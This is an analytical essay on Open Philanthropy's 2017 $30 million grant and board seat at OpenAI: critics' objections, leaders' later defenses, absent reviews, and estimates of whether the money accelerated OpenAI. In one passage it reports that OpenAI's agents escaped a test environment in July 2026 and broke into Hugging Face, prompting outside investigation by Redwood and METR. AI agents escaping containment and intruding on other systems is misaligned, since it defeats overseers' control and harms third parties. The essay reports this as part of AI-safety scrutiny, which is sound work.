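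Open Philanthropy answered that it doubted MIRI's approach and found the quality of its work hard to judge. It increased its support for MIRI in October 2017, mainly because an outstanding machine-learning researcher had reviewed one piece of MIRI's work very favorably. Its technical advisers were still skeptical on balance. The comparison with MIRI is therefore useful to someone who already rates MIRI highly, but unlikely to persuade Open Philanthropy.

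When Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI, it aimed to cover about half of the institute's budget with $1.25 million a year, which implies a budget of around $2.5 million. At that rate, the $30 million given to OpenAI could have run the whole institute for 12 years; Fowler estimated roughly a decade. He also suggested that the money could have paid for a Super Bowl advertisement about AI safety every year for three to five years, or saved the lives of about 1,300 children, which works out at $23,000 each.

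Open Philanthropy had so much money to spare in 2017 that the OpenAI grant probably didn't take any away from the alternatives, although these comparisons assume it did. The grant instead used money that Moskovitz and Tuna would otherwise have given later, and nobody can say what they would have funded with it.

Karnofsky's time was scarcer than the money. Hoffman complained early on that OpenAI would take up a fair share of the hours Karnofsky had for AI safety. In *Effective Altruism is self-recommending*, Hoffman suggested that if Karnofsky wanted to direct safety research, he could ask Good Ventures for the money to start his own organization, where he would have full control and full responsibility. The grant was more than twice what OpenAI spent in 2016, so the same sum could have funded a lot of work. But Hoffman also admitted that he didn't think anyone had a good plan for working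 directly on AI risk, which makes his alternative less attractive.

### Trust without results

Hoffman's complaint about accountability began with GiveWell. When GiveWell chose among existing charities, it claimed only to know better than other donors. When Open Philanthropy began designing programs with its grantees, it claimed to judge a plan about as well as a charity's founder could. By paying for a board seat, it claimed better judgment than the people running OpenAI, before it had any particular program in mind. Each step relied on trust earned by the last one, yet as far as Hoffman could tell, nobody had checked whether GiveWell's original predictions had come true. He wanted people to wait for results before trusting the same group further.

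He compared all this to a confidence game, but he didn't call the grant unreasonable in itself. He allowed that insiders might know things he didn't, and he thought Karnofsky's presence might improve OpenAI slightly.

Hoffman also found a tension in Open Philanthropy's reasoning. In a footnote to the announcement, Open Philanthropy explained that it avoided supplying most of a group's budget because people might hold it more responsible for the group's actions than it wanted, and because its advice might distort the group's choices. Hoffman asked why a funder with those worries would pay for influence. One reasonable reply is that a director is only one voice among several and so has less sway than a dominant donor. But this means the influence Open Philanthropy was buying had to be fairly weak.

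Constantin argued that a funder is harder to hold accountable when it backs groups it hopes to improve. The good it does will happen "behind closed doors", where outsiders can't check it, whereas a funder that backs the most effective groups can publish its evidence.

Karnofsky described Open Philanthropy's safeguards that June in a talk that wasn't specifically about OpenAI, transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell San Francisco Research Event June 6, 2017* (2017). Staff attached predictions and probabilities to their grant proposals, and the foundation planned to score the predictions a few years later. It had not yet done much to evaluate its past impact, because 2016 was its first year of large-scale giving. Predictions about global catastrophes were especially difficult, so for AI Karnofsky would track how many people were working on safety and ask trusted advisers how good the work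 was.

That system could catch careless forecasting, but an outsider couldn't use it to learn whether the seat at OpenAI had achieved anything. Open Philanthropy's own staff and advisers would be the judges, and two of the advisers worked at OpenAI. Karnofsky also said that he and Tuna normally questioned the staff who proposed a grant before giving final approval. In this case, Karnofsky was going to take the board seat himself.

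### Fowler's call for consequences

By 2024 OpenAI was a very different organization, and Fowler wanted more than better record-keeping. His argument had three premises. First, it was becoming clear that OpenAI put too little weight on safety compared with building more capable AI. Second, this was the default outcome because people rarely turn down enormous profits or power, so altruistic promises deserve doubt when breaking them would bring such rewards and nobody can enforce them. Third, decision-makers who never suffer for terrible decisions have nothing at stake.

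He concluded that nobody involved in recommending the grant should come anywhere near AI safety decisions again. He named Karnofsky and Christiano, and wanted objective outsiders to re-examine potentially every major decision they had taken part in. (One reply pointed out that Christiano was only a technical adviser and bore less responsibility for the deal. He now sits on the OpenAI nonprofit's board, so Fowler's proposal has not had much effect.)

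The first reply was that the conclusion doesn't follow. Open Philanthropy expected the benefit to come from influence, so OpenAI could have behaved badly and still have behaved better than it would have without Karnofsky. Fowler agreed that the grant's purpose had not been to speed up OpenAI, but he thought the influence had been disappointing, and cited the board's failure to remove Altman in 2023. Another critic added that Open Philanthropy had also called general support for OpenAI "likely beneficial on its own". It was therefore not neutral about helping OpenAI grow, even if the case for the grant rested on influence.

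Defenders also accused Fowler of hindsight. When the board dismissed Altman, prediction market traders thought he might well not return. If he hadn't, few critics would now call the grant's effect on governance disappointing. And OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2017, so examples of companies chasing profit seemed irrelevant. Fowler answered that his argument covered power as well as money, and that nonprofits seek both.

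One participant argued that if the mistake was so predictable, somebody should have predicted it, which is a good test. Hoffman objected within weeks, but he warned about borrowed credibility and a race, rather than about commercial pressure overwhelming a nonprofit's board, which is closer to what Fowler had in mind. Another participant said he had argued publicly since 2018, the year after the grant, that working with laboratories from the inside would fail because of their incentives.

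Although Open Philanthropy would have struggled to foresee in 2017 how OpenAI's leaders would behave six years later, it could have checked OpenAI's bylaws and easily seen that the board seat gave Karnofsky little protection if those leaders turned against him.

The debate then moved to incentives. If a failed bet ends a career, funders will avoid risky bets, including good ones. They will also seldom be blamed for the opportunities they ignore, because hardly anyone notices those. Fowler's supporters said they wanted to judge the quality of the decision, whatever its result. One participant proposed looking at how leaders had treated their critics, because a leader who admits that a decision is close and then gets it wrong damages trust less than one who dismisses doubters.

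Someone else distinguished wasting money from funding a project with a clear risk of serious harm. Open Philanthropy's willingness to accept many failures is a good defense of grants that achieve nothing, but a much weaker defense of a grant that might have made a catastrophe more likely.

The last dispute was over how to learn from the decision. One participant recommended following Google's engineers, who write post-mortems after a system fails and assume that everyone meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. People then report problems freely because they don't expect punishment. Investigators who wrongly assume a moral failing at the start may never discover their mistake. In this case they would also need Karnofsky's help, because OpenAI's board met in private.

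An opponent replied that a review without blame works inside a company, where an executive can order it and act on the findings. Nobody had such authority over Karnofsky. Many people in AI safety also depended on Open Philanthropy's money, so it is hard to imagine them forcing out its leaders or insisting on an investigation. A review without blame would probably have produced more information than Fowler's approach, but only Open Philanthropy could have started one.

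### Buying the seat and failing to keep it

One participant in the 2024 debate thought that buying the board seat had been sensible and that the mistake was in how it was handled later. Paying $30 million for a seat at what became a leading AI company, whose nonprofit board might have kept control, still didn't look like a bad decision to this person, but the value was lost when the seat was. By their count, about half of OpenAI's board came from the safety side at the start of 2023, and none of it did a year later. They were surprised that Open Philanthropy and its allies had given so little priority to keeping one of their most important assets.

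This is hard to reconcile with Fowler's view, because if the seat was worth fighting to keep, it was presumably worth buying in the first place. But Open Philanthropy may have failed to keep the seat because the original deal apparently gave it no lasting claim to it. If it wanted influence for anything like the 20 years its argument covered, it would have done best to ask for a say over Karnofsky's successor before it committed the $30 million.

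## What Open Philanthropy's leaders said afterwards

### Karnofsky's answer in 2023

Karnofsky gave his fullest known public answer to the critics in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, published in early 2023. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy and had left OpenAI's board more than a year earlier. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked how he thought about grants that might do harm, citing the $30 million grant to OpenAI as an example people had raised.

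The conversation probably took place some time before it was published. In it, Karnofsky described Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as one of several billionaires trying to do as much good as possible. He is unlikely to have said that after FTX collapsed in November 2022. If the conversation predates the collapse, he was defending the grant before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month, and at least a year before the board dismissed Altman.

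He first described Open Philanthropy's general policy. Before a large grant, its staff tried hard to understand what could go wrong, so that they wouldn't act on a theory that was badly mistaken "in a way that we could have known" with a little more homework. If they still expected more good than harm, they generally went ahead and accepted that there would be side effects.

Karnofsky said that some people thought OpenAI had been bad for the world because it had advanced AI and added to the hype, which left less time to prepare. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time and that this is bad, all else being equal. He did not say that the grant had sped OpenAI up, and Moskovitz has denied that it did.

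But he didn't think all else was equal. OpenAI had done "a number of good things" and set some important precedents, though he named none of them. He also guessed that without OpenAI, some other company would be doing similar things with much less interest in the risks. In 2017, Christiano had called this the real dispute.

Comparing OpenAI with an imaginary company that might have replaced it is a better defense of OpenAI than of the grant. If OpenAI would have existed anyway, as Moskovitz believes, Open Philanthropy can take credit only for changes that its money or its director brought about, not for OpenAI being better than its replacement would have been. Karnofsky seemed to see this, because he called the grant "a completely different thing" from OpenAI's overall record. He said much of the grant's purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, and he thought this had brought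 benefits, though he didn't describe those either.

Karnofsky described the seat in a new way, as one that Open Philanthropy would have "for a few years" at a crucial early time. In its 2017 announcement, Open Philanthropy set no end date for the seat and justified the size of the grant partly by what might happen over 20 years. If Karnofsky had always expected to leave after a few years, giving up the seat in 2021 wasn't a failure by his own standards, and the critic who thought Open Philanthropy should have fought to keep it was judging the grant by a more ambitious goal. But he said this after he had left the board, so he may have been describing how things turned out rather than the original plan.

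His overall verdict is unclear. In the transcript, he says he doesn't look back on it as "one of the better grants we've made", then adds "not one of the worse ones". Either the transcript's "don't" is a mistake and he ranked it among the better grants, or he meant that it was neither. The first seems more likely, because he immediately added, beginning with "But certainly", that other things Open Philanthropy did had not worked out.

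Patel didn't ask Karnofsky whether he would make the grant again, and Karnofsky didn't say. He could think well of the grant and still wish he had asked for different terms.

It is reasonable to hold the grant to the homework standard he set, and it isn't clear that the grant meets it. Open Philanthropy's published case in 2017 didn't discuss the danger of speeding up AI, which Hoffman raised within weeks. Perhaps the staff had privately considered that danger and judged it small, but Karnofsky didn't say so to Patel.

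### A second-hand report of good results

The one account of why nobody at Open Philanthropy has named the benefits is hearsay. When someone on an effective altruism forum asked how Open Philanthropy had used the seat, one person replied from memory that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation, had once mentioned that it led to positive changes, but that a non-disclosure agreement kept her from naming them. Cotra reportedly didn't think the grant was a bad decision in retrospect.

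The commenter's account deserves some weight, but not much. The commenter gave no date or setting for the remark and didn't quote it. Cotra wasn't on OpenAI's board, so she had presumably learned what she knew from Karnofsky or from colleagues who had talked to him. She also worked for Open Philanthropy, whose decision she was assessing. But the commenter had no evident reason to invent the story, and it fits with Moskovitz's remark in the same discussion that he wasn't sure what could be shared "for legal reasons".

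Board members are ordinarily expected to keep confidences, so the explanation is believable, but Open Philanthropy could have given it whether the record was good or disappointing. While Open Philanthropy could not have published what OpenAI's directors said to each other, it could have asked OpenAI for permission to describe one or two results in general terms. OpenAI would have had little reason to refuse if the results made it look more careful.

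### The reviews Open Philanthropy planned

Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant informally every year and more thoroughly after three years, around March 2020, when it would apply its two tests for renewal. No public version of these reviews has surfaced, nor has any announcement about renewal.

In the foundation's annual progress post, *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Karnofsky put its AI grants for 2017 at about $40 million, so OpenAI received three-quarters of the total. He reported that staff had finished an internal "portfolio review" of the AI grants, covering their impact, the lessons learned and what to expect next, and said Open Philanthropy might publish a summary. Staff can't have had much to report about OpenAI, because its grant was less than a year old. Karnofsky saw "hints of impact" that year in criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, where he expected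 results sooner, but made no such claim for AI.

In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky (2019) mentioned new portfolio reviews from the criminal justice and farm animal teams, but none for AI. He said the foundation had not published summaries of those two reviews. The post doesn't mention OpenAI. It came out on 8 April 2019, four weeks after OpenAI announced its capped-profit company, when Karnofsky was on the board that would control that company. Creating the company was the biggest change in OpenAI's structure since its founding, and a natural occasion to tell readers whether the partnership was going as planned.

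The same post set out a plan for a team to provide "some degree of independent assessment" of program staff's reviews, which might have answered some of the critics. Karnofsky hoped that by 2020 Open Philanthropy would have a much better idea of its impact in at least one or two areas, but he didn't say which, and he warned that the work was at an early stage.

He had already explained why the public might never see such assessments. At a December 2017 talk, whose transcript GiveWell (2018) published, someone asked him whether any sizable grants had failed. He said some had, and described a program to match Haitian farm workers with American visas, which had recruited fewer people than the foundation hoped. He said Open Philanthropy would write about failures when the account would be educational or when people would be wondering, but would often keep them in-house because publishing too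 much could harm its programs and its relationships with grantees.

People were wondering about the OpenAI grant, but Open Philanthropy had made it mainly for the relationship with OpenAI, and a frank public review would have put that relationship at risk. Karnofsky would also have been publicly judging an organization he helped govern. These are good reasons for silence while he was a director. They are weaker after 2021, when Open Philanthropy no longer had a board seat to protect, although his duty of confidentiality may have continued.

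Open Philanthropy may still have carried out every review and found that the grant was doing well. But the three questions it published in 2017 have no published answers, apart from what Karnofsky and Moskovitz have said in conversation. It is also unclear how much a renewal would have mattered by 2020. OpenAI could raise money from investors by then, so another $10 million a year would have won less goodwill than it had in 2017.

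At the same December 2017 event, Karnofsky described the partnership more modestly than the announcement had. An audience member worried that a company like Google could spend enough on AI capabilities to drown out the safety work Open Philanthropy was funding. Karnofsky answered that a philanthropist has little to offer Google. He said the "major ongoing financial commitment" to OpenAI, a nonprofit that otherwise resembled an industry laboratory, was "at least a chance" to be involved with one such lab. He put more emphasis on building a field of safety researchers whom any company could ask for advice. He also thought Google DeepMind had a safety team partly because tiny nonprofits had raised concerns, which would be an example of influence without a board seat.

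### Karnofsky's views after joining Anthropic

Karnofsky has given several long interviews to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization that Open Philanthropy has funded heavily. He was still at Open Philanthropy for those in 2021 and 2023. In 2021 he discussed his essays on why this might be the most important century in history, and in 2023 he discussed how AI could take over the world and whether it is good to work at an especially careful lab.

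Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024 and joined Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, the following year. His wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president. He was working there when he recorded 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* in July 2025. The host, Rob Wiblin, put the family's stake at tens of millions of dollars or conceivably hundreds of millions. Karnofsky called the concern about bias "totally legitimate" and said that people shouldn't simply trust him.

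Wiblin asked Karnofsky whether he had become disillusioned with using unusual corporate structures, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, to restrain AI companies. Karnofsky said he was "less positive on it than I was". Five years earlier he had been keen on such structures, partly because little else in AI safety seemed solid. Governance seemed hard to undo, and he liked the idea of a company able to sacrifice profit. He had since given more weight to the ways these structures can go wrong and provoke a backlash. He still thought they were worth trying, and described Anthropic's version, a trust that helps choose its board, as an experiment with no guarantee of success.

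Five years before that interview, Karnofsky was a director of OpenAI, which had adopted one of these structures in 2019. He didn't mention the 2017 grant in this answer, which is hard to read as an apology. But the seat was valuable largely because a nonprofit board might keep control of OpenAI despite financial pressure, and Karnofsky now has less faith in that kind of protection than he did as a director.

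His view on the speed of AI progress hardly changed between the two interviews. In 2025 he said that if everyone who shared his fears about AI stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow a little. He would welcome the slowdown in itself, but he thought the overall result would be worse because the people left in charge would care less about the risks. He also thought one company's restraint would not change much because too many of the companies wanted to race.

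That argument is stronger for 2025 than for 2017. When Open Philanthropy made the grant, few organizations were openly trying to build transformative AI, so the pace and example of any one of them probably mattered more.

Karnofsky also gave advice relevant to joining a laboratory in order to improve it. Out of every ten talented people who care about safety, he would send eight or nine to the most responsible company they could find, and one or two to a less responsible one where they might be needed more. His impression was that people who had tried the second path tended to feel worse about how it had gone. He was talking about employees, who have less power than directors. Open Philanthropy also believed in 2017 that it was choosing a responsible laboratory, so this advice wouldn't have ruled out the grant, but much depended on judging OpenAI's leaders correctly.

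The largest change was that Karnofsky sounded less confident. Wiblin suggested that someone choosing a project in AI safety might be only 51% likely to do good and 49% likely to do harm. Karnofsky thought the odds were even closer to 50-50 if all effects on the long-run future are counted, and said he had to live with the possibility that his own impact would turn out to be negative. He accepted that better odds were reasonable for narrower goals. This is more candid than anything in the 2017 announcement, where Open Philanthropy described general support for OpenAI as likely to be beneficial even without the partnership. It also fits awkwardly with giving $30 million to one organization, because a funder that is nearly as likely to do harm as good would normally spread its money around.

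### Coefficient Giving and the view from 2026

Alexander Berger has run the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, since 2023. His public comments on its early work are favorable but general. He wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) that the first grants were old enough to show "material signs of our impact", and in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) he promised lessons about "the compounding value of early bets".

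Berger was more specific about AI in an interview that September, which Smith (2026) reported for the news site Semafor in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He thought the foundation's early bets on AI had "aged really well" and looked prescient, but he was speaking of its AI work as a whole and didn't mention the OpenAI grant. The prediction behind those bets, that AI would matter enormously, has clearly held up. That doesn't mean each grant did what the foundation wanted, and the OpenAI grant accounted for most of the money the foundation bet on AI in 2017.

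Smith's example of a successful bet was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control even if they can't be trusted. Coefficient Giving helped it get started and awarded it about $36.6 million in November 2025, more than Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers spent six days working on OpenAI's premises, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

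Funding outside expertise is a different way to influence a laboratory from holding a board seat. Karnofsky had a vote and a director's right to see OpenAI's records, while Redwood had access only because OpenAI allowed it. But Redwood and METR published their findings, and nobody has published an account of what Karnofsky's seat achieved. Berger also said that this kind of outside expertise "clearly would not exist" without philanthropy.

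Much of the new money for AI philanthropy will come from people who own shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, and TNW pointed out that a fall in those shares would reduce the funding for outside scrutiny of the companies. Anthropic's executives are also fond of Coefficient Giving, according to Smith, so Anthropic's owners could end up paying for investigations of its main competitor. Berger rejected the idea that his organization was becoming "the Anthropic Foundation" and said it didn't have the same personal stakes in the rivalry as the companies' leaders.

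## Whether the money sped up OpenAI

Moskovitz denies that the grant made OpenAI move faster. Tax filings and the evidence from Musk v. Altman allow a rough check of that claim. The money seems to have mattered a good deal in the winter of 2017–18, when OpenAI was close to running out of cash, and very little after the summer of 2019. But without the grant, OpenAI might have run short of cash and turned to richer backers sooner, so the grant didn't necessarily speed up AI.

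### The grant beside OpenAI's other money

In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) said it received about $133.2 million in donations from 2016 to 2020, so Open Philanthropy's $30 million was about 23% of the total. Musk testified that he gave $38 million, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Metz and Ghaffary (2024) reported in *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* that OpenAI had earlier counted less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. Open Philanthropy therefore supplied up to a third of the money from donors other than Musk. Altman told the jury that he gave $3.75 million at the start, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

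The donations came to only 13% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had committed at its launch.

The yearly figures come from the tax filings on ProPublica. Open Philanthropy's payments in the table are assumed to have been $10 million in each of the three years, as it had planned.

| Year | Donations | Spending | $10 million as a share of donations | $10 million as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
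| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | 30% | 35% |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | 20% | 19% |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million | 30% | Not comparable |

The nonprofit's reported spending fell sharply in 2019 because most of the staff moved to the capped-profit company, which these filings don't cover. The nonprofit ended that year with net assets of $30.8 million, about as much as the whole grant. A payment that arrived in 2019 may therefore have done little for research, unless the nonprofit invested the money in the company, in which case the investment would still count among the nonprofit's assets.

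Microsoft also helped by offering OpenAI, in September 2016, computing with a list price of $60 million for $10 million over three years. Musk objected to a clause under which OpenAI would promote Microsoft's products, writing that the terms made him "feel nauseous". Microsoft dropped the clause and offered the deal "for a full $50m", with either side free to leave at any time. At list prices the discount was worth more than Open Philanthropy's grant, but its real value was lower because large customers seldom pay list prices. The deal also didn't meet all of OpenAI's computing needs for long. In December 2018 Altman told Musk he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft, so by then OpenAI was relying on Google for much of it.

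In July 2019, OpenAI announced that Microsoft had invested $1 billion in the capped-profit company. That was 33 times the whole grant and 100 times one annual payment. If the grant changed how fast OpenAI moved, it did so mostly before that investment.

### What $10 million a year could buy

In the spring and summer of 2017, OpenAI's leaders decided that a lack of computing power was holding them back. Sutskever told Musk in June that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. Researchers had recently learned to link hundreds of chips for a single experiment, so he thought a lab needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to stay competitive.

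A month later he sent a plan, which OpenAI has published. He wanted to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips that laboratories use to train AI systems, to 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that the hardware would cost no more than $12 million and that running it over the next year would cost $5–6 million. One payment from Open Philanthropy would have covered more than half of the total, and the full grant would have covered all of it with about $12 million left over.

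The money would also have covered many salaries. In February 2016 Brockman was offering new researchers $175,000 a year plus a bonus of about $125,000. At that rate, $10 million would pay 33 people for a year, and OpenAI had about 40 staff at the start of 2017. It paid far more for stars such as Sutskever, who received $1.9 million in 2016.

OpenAI's accounts suggest that a growing share of extra money went to computing. Pay was about half of its spending in 2017. In 2018 pay and benefits were $15.4 million out of $51.5 million, according to Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, which itemizes that year's tax return. Subtracting those and the other labeled costs, such as rent, legal fees and travel, leaves about $31 million, most of which probably went to computing.

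$10 million was a lot of money to OpenAI but little by its rivals' standards. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had around 100,000 graphics processors and Facebook's laboratory 15,000 to 20,000. Even with 5,000, OpenAI would have had a twentieth as many as Google Brain. By late August, Brockman and Sutskever wanted to raise much more than $100 million at the outset, because they thought the data center they needed would cost that much by itself.

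### Musk stops paying

On 20 September 2017, as the founders' talks about a for-profit company broke down, Musk wrote that he would "no longer fund OpenAI" until the others had firmly committed to stay. He had already stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million. The last was in May, according to his deposition, as reported by Robertson (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. Another payment was ready when Jared Birchall, Musk's wealth manager, learned that funding was paused until the founders agreed on a way forward. Birchall's email appears in AIChief's *We are now hearing about the pause in quarterly donations*, a repost of The Verge's live coverage. Musk kept paying OpenAI's rent until 2020.

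OpenAI had lost $20 million a year in funding, at a time when it was spending less than $30 million. Altman testified that it was running "on a shoestring" with "an extremely short runway of cash", according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026). Musk testified, Robertson reported, that as far as he knew OpenAI could still cover its critical expenses. Both had a motive for their accounts, since Altman wanted the jury to think Musk had abandoned OpenAI and Musk wanted to show that he hadn't harmed it.

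The tax return is better evidence, and it mostly supports Altman. OpenAI finished 2017 with $6.8 million in cash and savings, less than three months of spending at that year's rate. It also owed $3 million that it had borrowed from one or more of its own officers, directors or key employees. Musk may still be right that no critical bill went unpaid, but that would be partly because of this borrowing.

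If Open Philanthropy made its first payment of $10 million by December, OpenAI would have ended the year $3.2 million short without that money. On those figures, it would have run out of money in November. It wouldn't necessarily have closed, since it could have cut its computing, borrowed more or asked another donor for money. But the shortfall is the best evidence that the grant made a practical difference.

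The grant mattered much less before Musk stopped paying. In November 2015, when he pushed to announce a $1 billion commitment, he promised to "cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide". He might well have filled a $10 million gap in early 2017, in which case the grant would mainly have saved him money. After September 2017, nobody could count on him to fill such gaps, and Open Philanthropy's remaining payments equaled about half of what he had been giving each year.

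Other donors did come forward, but more slowly than OpenAI hoped. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever believed they could raise hundreds of millions in donations, while Altman was sure only of tens of millions. OpenAI set out to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million. This matches the $49.9 million in donations on the tax return, so the amount raised included Open Philanthropy's money. The Verge's list of major donors includes Good Ventures, the video game executive Gabe Newell, the foundation of the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Amazon's cloud business and Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research. It also includes Fidelity Charitable, which passes on other people's gifts, so the original donor is unknown. OpenAI was already asking everyone it could and still missed its target by about half, so it is hard to believe that someone else would have replaced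 Open Philanthropy's share at once.

The grant's importance may depend heavily on the identity of a donor whom the 2018 return doesn't name. That donor pledged $20 million in 2017 and paid it in 2018. Open Philanthropy still owed exactly that amount after a first payment of $10 million, but under the announced terms only half of it was due in 2018. If the donor was someone else, OpenAI had another large donor when it most needed money, and the grant was less important than it looks. If the donor was Open Philanthropy, paying early, the foundation supplied 40% of OpenAI's donations in 2018 and probably kept it going.

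In January 2018 OpenAI's leaders were also discussing raising money through an initial coin offering, a public sale of digital tokens. Some of the safety staff worried about the side effects, Musk refused to support it, and OpenAI dropped the idea. Musk wanted OpenAI to join Tesla, his car company. By OpenAI's account, this would have given it a budget of $1 billion right away, nearly 20 times what it spent in 2018. The staff didn't want to work at Tesla, but they would have found it harder to refuse if OpenAI had run out of cash. Without the grant, OpenAI might therefore have joined Tesla and grown faster under Musk.

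### Moskovitz's defense and the urn

Moskovitz makes a similar argument in forum comments posted under his own name, which he wrote after talking to Karnofsky. He denies that OpenAI owed its existence to the grant. He argues that without the $30 million, OpenAI would have had less runway, so it would have held its 2019 fundraising round and created its for-profit company sooner. He also suggests that its first donors might have given more. He is "quite skeptical" that the grant added to the acceleration of AI and hopes that it slowed things down.

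One critic in the discussion answered that most people who make the complaint imagine an OpenAI with less money, or one that had to accept worse terms from investors, rather than a world without OpenAI. Moskovitz's point about OpenAI's existence doesn't address this fairer version of the objection.

Another participant thought Moskovitz was treating research as too predictable. Suppose OpenAI is drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a winning ball, which is an AI system impressive enough that investors will pay for the next stage. A lab with more money gets more draws. If it runs out of money before it wins, it may never raise the $1 billion.

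The participant's numbers were only for illustration, but under them the grant's effect depends heavily on how much other money OpenAI had. The grant's thirty draws alone give a 26% chance of at least one winner (1 − 0.99³⁰). OpenAI's other donations, about $103 million, would buy 103 draws and a 64.5% chance. Adding the grant raises that by about nine percentage points, to 73.7%. If OpenAI really had access to $1 billion, the grant would add about a thousandth of a percentage point. The participant accepted that the effect would be small if OpenAI had access to much more than $30 million.

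Moskovitz suggested that OpenAI would have had enough money without the grant, because its first backers had committed up to $1 billion. This is the weakest part of his defense, since Musk stopped his quarterly donations within months of the grant and the rest of the $1 billion was never donated.

His better reply is that without the grant, OpenAI would have needed to find $30 million at any valuation, which takes a much less impressive result than raising $1 billion. He had watched several funding rounds as a director of Vicarious, which did only research for most of its life. Those rounds took somebody excited by the story and some smaller milestones. When Vicarious later earned a little money from robotics, investors valued it less. Vicarious was a research laboratory too, so its rounds count against the participant's argument that frontier research is harder to fund predictably than a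 product built with existing methods. But it is one example, and Moskovitz wouldn't have had many rounds to watch at a laboratory that failed to raise money.

The disagreement depends on whether OpenAI's next backers would have insisted on a breakthrough first. The messages in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* suggest they wouldn't have. In January 2018 Brockman reported some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments" among the people he and Sutskever were talking to. In March Zilis told Musk that four or five large companies were interested in investing for a return capped at 50 times their money, apparently just to get access to OpenAI. By April Altman hoped to move ahead with a first round within four to six weeks. OpenAI didn't announce the round until March 2019, but investors were interested more than a year before the Microsoft deal.

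If there was a 90% chance that investors would back OpenAI without a winning ball, the nine-point gain from the grant matters only in the other 10% of cases, and raises the chance of funding by a little under one point. If the chance was 50%, the increase is between four and five points. I would not put a precise figure on the chance, but the messages are better evidence for 90% than for 50%.

The urn reply is still somewhat persuasive because investors had one result to look at. In August 2017 OpenAI's program beat top human players in one-on-one games of Dota 2, and Musk told the others that night that this was "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. If the grant had already paid for some of the computing behind that win, it also helped attract the investors. But Sutskever had been predicting the win since June, so Open Philanthropy's first payment can't have had long to contribute.

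### The runway calculation

Moskovitz's main claim can be written as a formula. Without a grant of size G, a laboratory that spends S a month would run out of money, and so need to raise more, G/S months sooner. OpenAI spent about $2.4 million a month in 2017, so the $30 million grant would cover 12.6 months of spending. At the 2018 rate of $4.3 million a month, it would cover seven.

The effect on the pace of research then depends on the next funding round. A hypothetical laboratory has $96 million, including a $30 million grant, and spends $4 million a month. It runs out after 24 months, raises a large round and spends $20 million a month from then on. Without the grant, it would have $66 million and run out after 16.5 months. The table shows its total spending over three years.

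| Case | Next round | Spending over three years |
|---|---|---|
| With the grant | Month 24, then $20 million a month | $336 million |
| No grant, same round sooner | Month 16.5, then $20 million a month | $456 million |
| No grant, smaller round | Month 16.5, then $10 million a month | $261 million |
| No grant, no round | None, and the laboratory closes | $66 million |

If the laboratory can raise the same round early, the grant slows it down. It stays at the lower spending rate for 7.5 more months and spends $120 million less overall. This is what Moskovitz hopes happened. In this example, the grant speeds the laboratory up instead if the early round supports less than about $14 million a month. Moskovitz mentioned less funding or a smaller valuation as a likely result of having less money, so his account is consistent with the grant having sped OpenAI up.

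The risk of failure also matters. If the early round would be just as large but might not happen at all, the grant speeds up the laboratory on average when going without it adds more than about a 31% chance of failure. Over five years, the threshold falls to 14%, because closing means losing more years of heavy spending.

The formula probably exaggerates how far the grant delayed the Microsoft deal. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth. The nonprofit held only about $19 million in cash at the end of that month, so he was presumably counting money that the first investors had promised. OpenAI went to Microsoft because it wanted billions for computing, not because it was about to run out of money, and it would have wanted those billions even with $30 million less. Without the grant, OpenAI would have felt the shortage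 earlier, while it was looking for donors and first investors in late 2017 and 2018. It had the least to show them then, so a smaller or failed round would have been more likely than in 2019.

### From OpenAI's pace to everyone's

Even if the grant sped up OpenAI, it may have done little to speed up AI as a whole. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, estimated in January 2018 that DeepMind's operating expenses had been around $250 million in 2016, not counting computing. One payment from Open Philanthropy was 4% of that.

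But OpenAI published much of its work, and its rivals used it. In July 2017 Sutskever reported that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated figures to run obstacle courses. Karpathy warned Musk that a laboratory that published its research but couldn't keep up with Google "might in fact be making things worse", because Google could copy any advance and apply it at a larger scale. On this view, some of Open Philanthropy's money also helped DeepMind, which is close to what Hoffman had feared.

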